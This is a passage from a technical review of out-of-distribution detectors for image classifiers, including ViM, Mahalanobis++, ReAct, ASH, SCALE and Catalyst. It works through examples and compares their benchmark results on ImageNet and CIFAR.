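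Yahiaoui and colleagues point out that the stored collection also needs maintenance when the training data change. As a compromise, their detector groups similar training images and stores only the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity in each group. One version of its score counts how many of a new image's values fall outside the best-fitting group's ranges.

Müller and Hein tested detectors on eight CIFAR-100 classifiers. Nearest neighbours had an average FPR95 of 50.9%, compared with 62.1% for confidence, 52.5% for plain Mahalanobis distance and 44.1% for Mahalanobis++. Nearest neighbours and Mahalanobis++ both ignore the length of the feature vector, so the advantage of Mahalanobis++ over nearest neighbours probably comes from its covariance matrix, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where training images hardly vary.

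### ViM

Some unfamiliar images stand out in the features but not in the logits, and others do the reverse. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, therefore combine the two sources. The name stands for virtual-logit matching, because the detector adds an invented logit for an "unknown" class. Bitterwolf and colleagues set out the computation, which has four steps:

1. Shift the features by a fixed vector that absorbs the constants b of the last layer, and find the D directions along which the training features extend furthest. These directions form the main subspace.
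2. For a new image, remove the part of the feature vector that lies in the main subspace. What is left is the residual, and its length is r.
3. Multiply r by a constant α to obtain the virtual logit. The constant is the sum of the largest logits of the training images divided by the sum of their residual lengths, so that real and virtual logits have a similar size.
4. Apply softmax to all the logits, including the virtual one. The higher the probability of the virtual class, the less familiar the image.

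The pizza photograph has logits of 4, 2 and 1. If the training images have an average largest logit of 4 and an average residual length of 0.5, then α is 8. If the photograph's residual length is 0.3, its virtual logit is 2.4 and the unknown class gets a probability of 14.6%. An unfamiliar image with the same three logits but a residual length of 0.8 has a virtual logit of 6.4, which raises the probability to 90.3%. The two images would have the same confidence and the same energy score.

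The ranking can be written more simply. Ordering images by the probability of the virtual class gives the same result as using

S(x) = energy score − αr.

ViM is the energy score minus a penalty for features outside the main subspace. In the example, the energy score is 4.17 for both images, and the penalty reduces it to 1.77 for the pizza and −2.23 for the unfamiliar image.

Such a penalty helps most when an image contains something the training images lack. On the ResNet-50 that Müller and Hein tested, ViM had an average FPR95 of 32.4% on the far-OOD sets, compared with 66.2% for plain confidence. On the near-OOD sets, ViM was slightly worse, at 84.1% compared with 80.7%. A near-OOD image may consist largely of familiar features and so leave only a small residual.

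### GRAM and fDBD

GRAM uses features from all the hidden layers, not only the last one. A layer of a typical image network produces many small maps, each showing where one pattern occurs in the picture. Multiplying two maps position by position and adding up the products gives a number that is large when both patterns are strong in the same places. The Gram matrix contains these numbers for every pair of maps. Sastry and Oore (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices*, record the lowest and highest value of each entry over the training images. As *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) explains, the detector compares a new image with the ranges for its predicted class, at each layer and for several powers of the maps, and adds up the deviations. Sastry and Oore report that on far-OOD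 images GRAM generally matched or beat the leading detectors of the time, including some tuned on OOD images. GRAM responds to texture and style, which may explain this result, but a change in the look of a known class could therefore also trigger it.

fDBD, from *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023), measures how far the features would have to move before the classifier changed its label. The distance to the boundary with another class is the gap between the two logits divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. For the pizza photograph with features (2, 1), the gap to sushi is 2 and the divisor is 1, while the gap to salad is 3 and the divisor is 1.5, so both distances are 2. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* gives the full score, which averages these distances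 over the other classes and divides by the distance from the features to the mean of all training features. If that mean is (1, 1), the pizza scores 2/1 = 2. An image with features (2, 5) is equally far from the boundaries but much farther from the mean, so it scores only 0.49. The detector has no settings to tune and needs only one stored vector from the training data.

### Why Mahalanobis distance failed on ResNet-50

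In the older ImageNet comparisons, Mahalanobis distance was the worst detector, with an FPR95 of 87.4% on a ResNet-50. Müller and Hein tested 16 detectors on 44 ImageNet classifiers, and the normalised form of Mahalanobis distance did best on 30 of them. The table gives FPR95 averaged over NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, another set of varied photographs.

| Detector | Average of 44 classifiers | SwinV2-B | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, contrastive |
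|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.7% | 43.4% | 72.0% | 54.0% |
| fDBD | 47.8% | 38.4% | 74.8% | 48.0% |
| Nearest neighbours | 48.9% | 40.0% | 67.8% | 47.0% |
| ViM | 41.9% | 35.7% | 53.1% | 72.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5% | 41.6% | 49.5% | 95.5% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9% | 26.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8% | 36.9% | 62.5% | 90.2% |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9% | 30.6% | 70.4% | 63.7% |

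The type of network cannot be the whole explanation, because the classifiers in the last two columns are both ResNet-50s, yet plain Mahalanobis distance is the best detector in the table for one and the worst for the other. The two classifiers were trained differently. Contrastive training pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart, but it usually compares only the features' directions. That may leave their lengths uncontrolled, which would explain why normalising lowers the FPR95 from 95.5% to 44.5%.

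Two versions of the vision transformer ViT-B/16 allow a cleaner comparison. Both started from the same augreg network, but their final training on ImageNet used different learning rates and altered the images differently. The second is slightly more accurate (85.1% compared with 84.5%), but its feature lengths vary much more. Plain Mahalanobis distance had an FPR95 of 25.7% on the first and 54.2% on the second. Normalising the features lowered the second model's FPR95 to 38.2% but raised the first's to 28.3%.

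Feature length is therefore a plausible cause of the old 87.4%, though these experiments do not prove it. The ordinary ResNet-50 in the table is 80.9% accurate, while Krumpl and colleagues report 76.19% for the original training, so the older comparisons probably used different weights. They also used different OOD images. On the newer ResNet-50, normalising made the average slightly worse. FPR95 fell from 75.5% to 65.4% on near-OOD images but rose from 32.2% to 43.0% on far-OOD images, so the length must have carried some useful information for detecting far-OOD images.

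A developer can check for the problem without OOD images by measuring how much the feature lengths vary within and between the known classes. If they vary widely, normalising is likely to help, as it did for 41 of the 44 classifiers. However, difficult images remain hard to detect after normalising. On the look-alikes collected in *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), a normalised Mahalanobis detector was best for six of eight classifiers, but the lowest FPR95 was still 64.4%.

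## Detectors that clip, prune or scale activations

Activation-shaping detectors change an image's features before the last layer turns them into logits, and then usually apply the energy score. This adds very little computation, because the backbone accounts for nearly all of the total and runs only once.

Altering the activations helps only if it affects familiar and unfamiliar images differently. These detectors rely mainly on one difference between the two: an unfamiliar image often produces a few activations that are much larger than the rest.

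### Clipping with ReAct

*ReAct* (2021) replaces every activation above a cap c with the cap itself:

āⱼ = min(aⱼ, c)

The developer sets the cap c to a percentile of all the network's activations on ID images. At the 90th percentile, 90% of those activations lie below c and stay unchanged.

The survey *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the observation behind the method. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, every entry of the feature vector has nearly the same average and spread on ID images. On OOD images, the averages vary much more from entry to entry and have sharp positive peaks.

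One plausible cause of these spikes is batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 repeats throughout its backbone. It subtracts a mean from each value and divides by a standard deviation, both calculated from the training images. If a value had a standard deviation of 0.5 in training and an unfamiliar image pushes it 3 above the training mean, normalising turns it into 6, far outside the range that later layers received during training. More generally, training uses only images of known classes, so nothing keeps the activations moderate on other images.

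Suppose a network has five activations and its leading class has a weight of 1 for each, with b = 0, so the logit of that class is the sum of the activations. If the other logits are much lower, the energy score nearly equals that sum. A familiar image has the activations (3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1), which sum to 10, and an unfamiliar one has (4, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which sum to 8. Capping each activation at 2.5 reduces the sums to 9.5 and 6, so the gap grows from 2 to 3.5.

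The benefit of clipping is clearer with a larger spike. If the unfamiliar image's first activation were 7 instead of 4, its sum would be 11, and the energy score would rank it above the familiar image. After clipping, its sum would still be 6.

### Removing weights with DICE

DICE (Sun and Li, 2022) removes weights from the last layer and leaves the activations unchanged. *Catalyst* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation. For each class and each activation, the developer multiplies the weight by the activation and averages the product over the training images to get the weight's average contribution to that class's logit. DICE keeps the weights with the largest contributions, sets the rest to zero, and computes the energy score from the resulting logits.

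For example, a weight of 1.5 on an activation that averages 2 contributes 3 on average, while a weight of 2 on an activation that averages 0.1 contributes only 0.2. DICE would remove the larger weight first because it contributes less. An unfamiliar image might raise that rarely used activation to 3, which would add 6 to the logit if DICE had not removed the weight.

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument for their detector, OPNP, in *Optimal Parameter and Neuron Pruning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They rank weights by sensitivity, which is how much the energy score changes on average over the training images when a weight changes slightly. For a weight in the last layer, this is the activation multiplied by the class's softmax probability. Weights with almost no sensitivity on the training images should matter more on other images, because the developer selected them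 for being unimportant on the training images. Removing them should therefore lower the logits of OOD images more than those of training images. They report that the measured sensitivities agree with this.

OPNP also removes the few most sensitive weights, which is meant to help the network generalise. But by the same argument, this step lowers the logits of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off, and found that detection improved when they removed very few of these weights and got worse when they removed many.

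### The three forms of ASH

Djurisic and colleagues proposed ASH, short for activation shaping, in 2022. DICE removes the same weights for every image, but ASH decides what to remove separately for each one. It finds the p-th percentile of the image's own activations and sets everything below that value to zero. The three forms differ in what they do with the surviving activations:

- ASH-P leaves them unchanged.
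- ASH-B replaces each of them with the same constant, s/n, where s is the sum of all activations before pruning and n is the number of survivors.
- ASH-S multiplies each of them by exp(r), where r is the sum of the activations before pruning divided by the sum after it.

The table applies the three forms to the five activations above and keeps the top two.

| Treatment | Familiar image | Sum | Unfamiliar image | Sum |
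|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1 | 10 | 4, 3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 8 |
| ASH-P | 3, 2.5, 0, 0, 0 | 5.5 | 4, 3, 0, 0, 0 | 7 |
| ASH-B | 5, 5, 0, 0, 0 | 10 | 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| ASH-S | 18.5, 15.4, 0, 0, 0 | 33.9 | 12.5, 9.4, 0, 0, 0 | 22.0 |

For the familiar image, r is 10/5.5 = 1.82 and the factor exp(r) is 6.16. For the unfamiliar image, r is 8/7 = 1.14 and the factor is 3.14. The familiar image gets the larger factor because its activity is spread more evenly, so pruning removes more of it.

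ASH needs no training data because it computes a separate threshold for each image, which also works better than a shared threshold. When Djurisic and colleagues used one threshold computed from all the training images, the average FPR95 of ASH-S at 90% pruning rose from 22.80% to 54.74%. Performance also depends on where pruning happens. Applying ASH-S inside the third of ResNet-50's four blocks raised FPR95 to 98.51% and cut the classifier's accuracy to 5.21%.

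### Results on ImageNet

Djurisic and colleagues tested ASH on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with the four older OOD sets. The table gives FPR95.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 54.99% | 70.83% | 73.99% | 68.00% | 66.95% |
| ODIN | 47.66% | 60.15% | 67.89% | 50.23% | 56.48% |
| Mahalanobis | 97.00% | 98.50% | 98.40% | 55.80% | 87.43% |
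| Energy score | 55.72% | 59.26% | 64.92% | 53.72% | 58.41% |
| ReAct | 20.38% | 24.20% | 33.85% | 47.30% | 31.43% |
| DICE | 25.63% | 35.15% | 46.49% | 31.72% | 34.75% |
| DICE and ReAct | 18.64% | 25.45% | 36.86% | 28.07% | 27.25% |
| ASH-P | 44.57% | 52.88% | 61.79% | 42.06% | 50.32% |
| ASH-B | 14.21% | 22.08% | 33.45% | 21.17% | 22.73% |
| ASH-S | 11.49% | 27.98% | 39.78% | 11.93% | 22.80% |

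ReAct nearly halves the energy score's FPR95, a much larger gain than any purely output-based score made on this test. It does little for textures, where ASH-S accepts only about one image in eight, but it does better than ASH-S on the two collections of scenes. The ASH rows use pruning levels of 60% for ASH-P, 65% for ASH-B and 90% for ASH-S. With ASH-S, the average FPR95 was 31.64% at 70% pruning and 40.49% at 99%, so a poor choice of level can lose much of the advantage.

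Clipping and pruning also alter the logits of familiar images, so they can change the labels the classifier assigns. ReAct lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.13% to 73.75%. From the same baseline, ASH-S lowered it to 76.01% when pruning 65% of activations and to 74.98% when pruning 90%.

A deployed system can avoid this loss of accuracy by running the last layer twice, once on the original activations for the label and once on the altered ones for the OOD score. For a ResNet-50 with 1,000 classes, the second run needs about two million multiplications, compared with billions for the backbone. The accuracy figures matter mainly to a developer who wants both results from a single run of that layer.

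Djurisic and colleagues tentatively suggested that ASH works because large networks produce more features than classification needs, and pruning removes the excess. They also published a call for other researchers to explain its success.

### The SCALE analysis

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection Enhancement*, analysed ASH-S and concluded that its benefit comes entirely from the multiplication by exp(r) and that pruning is harmful. Their detector, SCALE, computes r the same way as ASH-S but multiplies all the activations by exp(r), including those that ASH-S would remove.

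In the example with five activations, scaling alone gives sums of 10 × 6.16 = 61.6 for the familiar image and 8 × 3.14 = 25.1 for the unfamiliar one. The first sum is almost two and a half times the second, compared with about one and a half times under ASH-S. Pruning alone gives 5.5 and 7, which puts the two images in the wrong order.

Xu and colleagues assume that, before the network replaces negative values with zero, all activations of an image follow one Gaussian distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They also assume that μ/σ is higher for ID images than for OOD images. Under these assumptions, they state that for some range of pruning levels p, the activations that survive pruning make up a smaller share of the total on ID images than on OOD images. In the example, the share is 55% for the ID image and 87.5% for the OOD image.

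The reason is that a higher mean lifts all the activations, including the weak ones, so the strongest ones account for less of the total. With m = μ/σ, the share that survives pruning is

(1 − p)(m + C) / (mΦ(m) + φ(m)),

where φ is the height of the standard Gaussian curve, Φ is the area to the left of a point under it, and C is the average of the top 1 − p of a standard Gaussian. At p = 85%, C is 1.55. If m is 1 for an ID image and 0 for an OOD image, the top 15% of activations make up 35% of the ID image's total and 58% of the OOD image's. The corresponding scaling factors are 16.9 and 5.5.

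The published proof replaces 1/(1 + C/m) with 1 − C/m, which is accurate only when C/m is small, although the proposition concerns large values of C. The proposition still follows from the assumptions, because differentiating the exact formula shows that the share falls as m rises whenever the pruning threshold is above zero.

Xu and colleagues also use C to explain why SCALE gets worse when p exceeds about 85%. By their own definition, C keeps rising, from 1.55 at 85% to 2.06 at 95% and 2.67 at 99%, although they write that it starts to fall near 95%. They also give a more convincing reason, which is that at 99% only about 20 of the 2,048 activations are left to determine r, so its value becomes unreliable.

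The evidence for the Gaussian assumption is modest. Xu and colleagues ran a statistical test on each image's activations and reported average p-values between 0.083 and 0.296 for six image collections. These are above the usual limit of 0.05, which means only that the results do not clearly contradict the assumption. In a ResNet-50, the features are averages over many positions in the image, taken after the network has removed negative values, so they can be only approximately Gaussian.

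SCALE nevertheless did well in experiments. The next table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50 on the ImageNet tests of OpenOOD v1.5, along with the classifier's accuracy. (The FPR95 values from this benchmark are not comparable with those above. For the energy score on iNaturalist, for example, OpenOOD gives 31.33% instead of 55.72%, though the AUROCs are almost equal, probably because it counts OOD images as positive.)

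| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 76.02% | 85.23% | 76.18% |
| Energy score | 75.89% | 89.47% | 76.18% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% | 75.58% |
| ASH-S | 79.63% | 96.47% | 75.51% |
| SCALE | 81.36% | 96.53% | 76.18% |

SCALE beats ASH-S by 1.7 percentage points on near-OOD images and by almost nothing on far-OOD images. On ASH's four test sets, SCALE lowered the average FPR95 from 22.80% to 20.05%.

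Xu and colleagues also used r in training. They fine-tuned the ResNet-50 for ten more epochs, or passes through the training data, giving more weight to images with a high r. This raised SCALE's near-OOD AUROC to 84.01%. Fine-tuning for ten epochs without this weighting raised it to 82.67%, so about half of the gain came from training longer.

### Does pruning help or hurt?

ASH's table contradicts the claim that pruning is harmful. ASH-P, which only prunes, had an average FPR95 of 50.32%, compared with 58.41% for the plain energy score, and did better on all four OOD sets. It also lowered the average for MobileNetV2, a smaller ImageNet network, from 62.39% to 57.15%. However, Xu and colleagues report that AUROC for a ResNet-50 falls steadily as the pruning level rises.

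The choice of test images may explain part of the conflict. Xu and colleagues ran their main ImageNet experiments on OpenOOD, which includes near-OOD images, while ASH's four sets contain mostly plants, scenes and textures. An unfair baseline does not explain the conflict. Djurisic and colleagues took the energy score's 58.41% from earlier work, but they got 57.47% when they ran it themselves, still seven points worse than ASH-P.

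The theoretical argument also has a gap. Xu and colleagues show that pruning removes a larger share of total activation from an ID image than from an OOD image, and infer that it lowers the ID image's energy score more. But a logit is a weighted sum whose weights can be negative, so the effect of pruning depends on how much the removed activations contributed to the logit.

Suppose the leading class for the familiar image has weights (1, 1, 0.2, −0.5, −0.5). Its logit rises from 4.65 to 5.5 after pruning, because the weak activations mostly counted against the class. A different class leads for the unfamiliar image, with weights (1, 0.2, 1, 1, 1). Its logit falls from 5.6 to 4.6, because part of it came from weak activations. The familiar image now has the higher logit, as it should, even though pruning removed 45% of its total activation and only 12.5% of the unfamiliar image's.

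Two of ASH's results suggest that something like this happens in real networks. ASH-B keeps the sum of the activations unchanged but concentrates it in the strongest ones. If only the sum mattered, ASH-B would perform like the plain energy score, but its FPR95 is 22.73% instead of 58.41%. Djurisic and colleagues also tried ASH-S with the factor r in place of exp(r), which restores the original sum in the same way. Its FPR95 was 36.72%, also well below that of the energy score.

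In another experiment, Djurisic and colleagues pruned 65% of the activations and replaced each remaining one with a random number between 0 and 10. About 717 activations remained, so their sum was close to 3,600 for every image and carried almost no information. The detector still reached an FPR95 of 45.37%. It must have relied on which activations remained, since these differ between images and fit the weights of some known class better when the image is familiar.

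ASH-S and SCALE both multiply activations by exp(r), and when they use the same level, they differ only in that ASH-S also prunes. Comparing them is therefore a fairly direct test of whether pruning still helps after scaling. In tests by Xu and colleagues, SCALE was better on average, although ASH-S was slightly better on textures, with an FPR95 of 11.93% compared with 12.93% for SCALE.

Hassan and colleagues later ran ASH and SCALE on eight networks. On the four trained on ImageNet, SCALE's average FPR95 was 0.9 to 4.4 percentage points lower than ASH's. On the four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, ASH had the lower average on three. The largest difference was for a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10, where ASH's average was 11.71% and SCALE's was 19.88%. Xu and colleagues had found the opposite for a DenseNet-101 on the same task, with 15.05% for ASH-S and 12.57% for SCALE. The two DenseNets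 differ slightly in accuracy, so they are not the same trained network.

Scaling without pruning is therefore a reasonable default for an ImageNet classifier. Pruning clearly helped when it was the only change to the activations, and sometimes helped after scaling too, so it does not always harm detection.

Both ReAct and ASH lower the scores of images with a few dominant activations relative to other images, even though ReAct reduces the strongest activations and ASH keeps only those. ReAct cuts the peaks, and ASH's factor exp(r) scales these images up less. This overlap may be why combining the two helped less than one might expect. Adding ASH to ReAct lowered the average FPR95 on ImageNet from 31.43% to 24.88%, but ASH-S alone reached 22.80%.

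### Can scaling change the label?

Xu and colleagues state that SCALE guarantees unchanged accuracy, because multiplying all the activations by the same number preserves the order of the logits. Their formula, however, includes the constants b, which SCALE does not multiply:

z′ = exp(r)Wa + b

Suppose the food classifier computes weighted sums of 2.0 for sushi and 1.8 for pizza, then adds constants of 0 and 0.3. The logits are 2.0 and 2.1, so the label is "pizza". If exp(r) is 3, the logits become 6.0 and 5.7, and the label changes to "sushi". This can happen only when the original winning class had a lower weighted sum than another class. If there are no constants, or every class has the same one, scaling can't change the label.

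Such changes seem to be rare. The ResNet-50's accuracy was 76.18% with and without SCALE, and the accuracies of the two CIFAR classifiers that Xu and colleagues tested did not change either. A few labels could still have changed if their effects on accuracy cancelled out. The constants in these networks are presumably small compared with the differences between the weighted sums. A developer who needs to guarantee that the label stays the same can take it from the original logits.

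### Catalyst

All the detectors above start from the feature vector, but the backbone computes more detailed maps just before it. In a ResNet-50, each of the 2,048 features is the average of a 7 by 7 map that shows how strongly one pattern occurs at each position in the image. Averaging discards the variation within the map. With four positions instead of 49, the maps (8, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both average 2, although the first could come from a strong response in one place and the second from a weak response everywhere.

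Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Neural Activation Prior*, used this information before Catalyst did. They compared maps with equal averages in a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and found that ID images had clearly higher maxima than textures. Their score divides each map's maximum by its average, squares the ratio and averages the result over all maps. The two small maps would contribute 16 and 1. They then multiply this score by the energy score.

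Catalyst, published in February 2026, also multiplies an existing score by a number computed from the maps, but it obtains that number differently:

1. For each map, compute its mean, its standard deviation or its maximum. The developer chooses one of the three for all maps.
2. Clip each result at a cap, as ReAct does with activations.
3. Add up the clipped values to get a factor γ.
4. Multiply the image's OOD score by γ.

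The developer sets the cap at a percentile of the activation values on ID images. Hassan and colleagues chose this percentile without real OOD images by adding random noise to ID images and picking the percentile that best separated the noisy copies from the originals.

For the ResNet-50 and the four older OOD sets, they report these average FPR95 values:

| Score | Alone | With means | With standard deviations | With maxima |
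|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 57.48% | 28.42% | 29.75% | 29.89% |
| ReAct | 30.77% | 17.02% | 17.46% | 17.64% |

Their own runs gave 22.83% for ASH and 21.89% for SCALE. The headline claim of a 22.25% reduction on ImageNet is relative to SCALE's result. The absolute drop, from 21.89% to 17.02%, is 4.9 percentage points.

On ResNet-50, the gain must come from using the clipped sum of the features as evidence alongside the logits, because the means, which are the ordinary features, did slightly better than the standard deviations and maxima. These results do not support Hassan and colleagues' explanation, which attributes the improvement to information lost in averaging. That information does seem to matter for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where the energy score's FPR95 was 24.85% with the means and 16.59% with the maxima.

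The clipped sum also helps a detector that ignores the logits. When Hassan and colleagues divided the nearest-neighbour distance by γ, using the means, the average FPR95 on the ResNet-50 fell from 64.05% to 31.11%. They had not tuned their basic nearest-neighbour detector for the best results, so part of the gain may reflect a weak starting point.

The Catalyst paper also offers a proof that the method widens the gap between the average scores of ID and OOD images. The proof assumes that γ is on average at least as large for ID images as for OOD images, is at least 1 on average for both, and is uncorrelated with the original score. The last assumption is doubtful when γ is a sum of the same activations that produce the logits. A wider gap between averages also does not ensure better detection, so the case for Catalyst depends on its experiments. If γ were 2 for every image, the gap would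 double, but the images would keep the same order and AUROC would not change.

Those experiments cover only convolutional networks, such as ResNets and DenseNets. Hassan and colleagues write that vision transformers would need substantial further work. Catalyst also helped little with images that resemble the known classes. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and tested with CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, FPR95 was 52.32% with the energy score, 52.04% with ReAct, 55.58% with SCALE and 57.14% with ASH. Combining ReAct with Catalyst lowered FPR95 to 49.62%, so the detector still accepted about half of the unfamiliar images.

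## How the detectors fare on other classifiers and harder images

Researchers developed many of these detectors on a ResNet-50 with its original training and tested them on a few image collections. A developer with a newer classifier needs to know whether the detectors' rankings still hold, and whether the test images were as foreign as researchers assumed.

### Known classes hidden in the test sets

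Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of 11 collections that serve as OOD sets for ImageNet classifiers. In three of them, more than half of the images showed an ImageNet class. Some of the overlap comes from the labels, such as the Places category "hayfield", since "hay" is an ImageNet class. The rest comes from objects that happen to be in the picture, such as a zebra in the "striped" category of Textures or a plate next to a table knife.

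Such images distort a test because a detector that correctly accepts them gets a worse result. One OOD photograph shows a flying fox, which is outside the 1,000 classes, with oranges in the background. A vision transformer recognised the oranges with enough confidence for the detector to accept the image, which counted as an error. A ResNet-50 mistook the animal for a squirrel monkey, but with such low confidence that the detector rejected the image, which counted as a success.

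The effect on published results can be large. In the ImageNet comparison by Djurisic and colleagues, ASH-B had the best result on Places, accepting only 33.45% of the images. If 59.5% of the Places images show a known class, ASH-B rejected at least 26 of every 100 even though the classifier had a suitable label for them. A detector that followed the rule perfectly would accept about 95% of the images with known classes, so its FPR95 would be about 57%.

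Rozumnyi and colleagues used EVA02-L, a large vision transformer and the most accurate classifier in their study, to measure the effect of cleaning. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on each full collection and on the images that Bitterwolf's team had inspected and found free of known classes. The table gives the lowest FPR95 in each case.

| Collection | Images with a known class | FPR95, full collection | FPR95, cleaned sample |
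|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% | 25.3% | 9.2% |
| Species | 57.0% | 40.2% | 15.1% |
| SSB-easy | 53.4% | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% | 33.1% | 24.0% |
| COOD | 38.2% | 13.8% | 9.0% |
| ImageNet-1k-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% |
| 360OpenSet | 26.9% | 11.9% | 7.2% |
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% | 5.8% | 4.3% |
| iNaturalist | 2.5% | 1.2% | 0.5% |

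On average, cleaning lowered FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%. The cleaned samples contain only 151 to 383 images each, and picking the best of 21 detectors on so few images favours detectors that did well by chance. This bias seems small, because a single detector for all 2,715 cleaned images had an FPR95 of 12.2%, compared with an average of 11.2% over the same images for detectors chosen separately for each sample. SSB-hard and ImageNet-1k-OOD remain difficult after cleaning, so hidden known classes explain only part of the errors on them.

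Removing images of known classes from a test set can also change the gap between detectors. For a vision transformer that Bitterwolf and colleagues tested, removing those images from Species lowered FPR95 by 25.6 percentage points for the confidence detector and 33.2 for the Mahalanobis distance detector.

Their own collection, NINCO, avoids the problem because they checked every image and dropped any where a known object was even partly visible or where they couldn't tell. They argue that software can't do this filtering, because a program that could find every such object would already have solved the task the test is meant to pose.

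### A common benchmark

OpenOOD v1.5, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, uses the same test images and procedure for every detector. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) describes the benchmark's protocol for ImageNet classifiers, which uses SSB-hard and NINCO as the near-OOD sets and iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as the far-OOD sets. The benchmark averages the results within each group before combining the two, so the three far-OOD sets do not outweigh the two near-OOD ones. Detectors with adjustable settings are tuned on separate validation images, some of which are OOD.

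The benchmark no longer relies on Places, but it still includes SSB-hard, where 41.6% of the inspected images showed a known class. A detector that separated known from unknown classes perfectly would do no better than chance at telling those images from ordinary ID images, so its AUROC on SSB-hard would be about 0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50% = 79%. EVA02-L reached 92.7% with its best detector, which must have also given low scores to many images with known objects. Some of these objects are probably small or in the background, where even a good classifier may miss them.

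### One network trained in 56 ways

Results can differ between two classifiers because the networks have different designs or because they learned from different images. To exclude both causes, Krumpl and colleagues compared 56 ResNet-50 classifiers in a study published in January 2026. All 56 learned from ImageNet, but each had a different training recipe. Besides the original one, the recipes included:

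- data augmentation, which alters the training images, for example by blending two photographs
- adversarial training, which uses images with small changes designed to mislead the classifier
- contrastive training
- longer recipes that combine many techniques to raise accuracy

The evaluation covered 21 detectors on each classifier, using eight out-of-distribution (OOD) image sets. Five came from OpenOOD, and the other three came from the extreme group (digits and clothing) and the synthetic group.

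One aim was to test the common belief that more accurate classifiers are better at detecting unfamiliar images. Over all the classifiers, the rank correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.04. (A rank correlation is 1 if two orderings match and −1 if one reverses the other.) AUROC rose with accuracy up to the original recipe's 76.19% (correlation 0.38), then fell slightly as accuracy rose further (correlation −0.082).

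The rise is weak evidence that ordinary improvements in accuracy help detection, because most of the less accurate classifiers had gone through adversarial training, which lowers accuracy and also narrows the gaps between logits. The fall is very small, with a correlation of −0.082. Krumpl and colleagues report that it is statistically significant, but a correlation that weak needs well over a thousand observations to reach the significance level they give. They presumably counted each combination of classifier, detector and OOD set separately, although results from the same classifier are not independent. The safest reading is that above 76% accuracy, a developer can't predict detection performance from accuracy.

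Both correlations also pool all 21 detectors, but a deployed system typically uses only one. AUROC rose steeply with accuracy for the confidence and GEN detectors, and only modestly for nearest neighbours and fDBD. Above 76.19% accuracy, AUROC fell clearly for SCALE and ReAct but barely for GEN and GRAM.

Krumpl and colleagues divided the variance in AUROC among its possible causes. The category of OOD image (near, far, extreme or synthetic) accounted for 34.2%. The second-largest share, 21.1%, came from the interaction between classifier and detector, meaning that the difference between detectors varies from one classifier to another. For example, if SCALE were ten points better than nearest neighbours on one classifier and ten points worse on another, the two detectors would have the same average across those classifiers.

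The interaction between classifier and detector accounted for far more of the variance than either choice alone. When Krumpl and colleagues left out the near-OOD images, its share rose to 33.4%. Near-OOD images are hard for every detector, which leaves less room for one to outperform another.

SCALE had the best mean rank of the 21 detectors over the 56 classifiers, but that rank was only 5.15 (95% confidence interval 4.08 to 6.22). GRAM's mean rank was 6.54, with a narrower interval of 5.84 to 7.24, so its rank varied less between classifiers. GRAM was not clearly worse than SCALE, because the two intervals overlap.

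The comparison may also slightly favour SCALE. Krumpl and colleagues chose SCALE's pruning level using validation data that included OOD images, which a developer may not have, whereas GRAM had no settings to choose.

### Why clipping and scaling suit plain training

SCALE, ASH and ReAct did best or nearly best on the ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe, the classifier researchers most often use to test new detectors. All three rely on unfamiliar images producing a few dominant activations.

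How a classifier is trained can change this pattern. MixUp blends pairs of training images, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another. According to Krumpl and colleagues, such techniques make the features sparser, with fewer large activations, and narrow the range of the largest logits, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

The earlier example with five activations shows how this could happen. SCALE multiplied the familiar image's activations by 6.16 and the unfamiliar image's by 3.14. Suppose a new recipe changes the familiar image's activations from (3, 2.5, 2, 1.5, 1) to the sparser (5, 4, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and leaves the other image's unchanged. The top two activations would then make up 90% of the familiar image's total, and its factor would fall to exp(10/9), or 3.04, slightly below the unfamiliar image's 3.14.

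GRAM and fDBD depend less on the absolute size of the activations. Averaged over the 56 classifiers, GRAM's AUROC was only 1.74% lower than with the original recipe, and fDBD's was 2.17% lower. Krumpl and colleagues therefore recommend detectors based on distances or feature statistics for classifiers with heavily modified training. For plainly trained classifiers, they consider the detectors that lead established benchmarks reliable.

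### Test images from ImageNet's own errors

Another weakness of OOD sets from other collections is that their images may differ from ImageNet's in style or resolution, so a detector can succeed by reacting to that difference instead of to the unknown class. Rozumnyi and colleagues reduced this problem in Fi-ImageNet-1k, published in September 2026, by looking for OOD images inside ImageNet's validation set.

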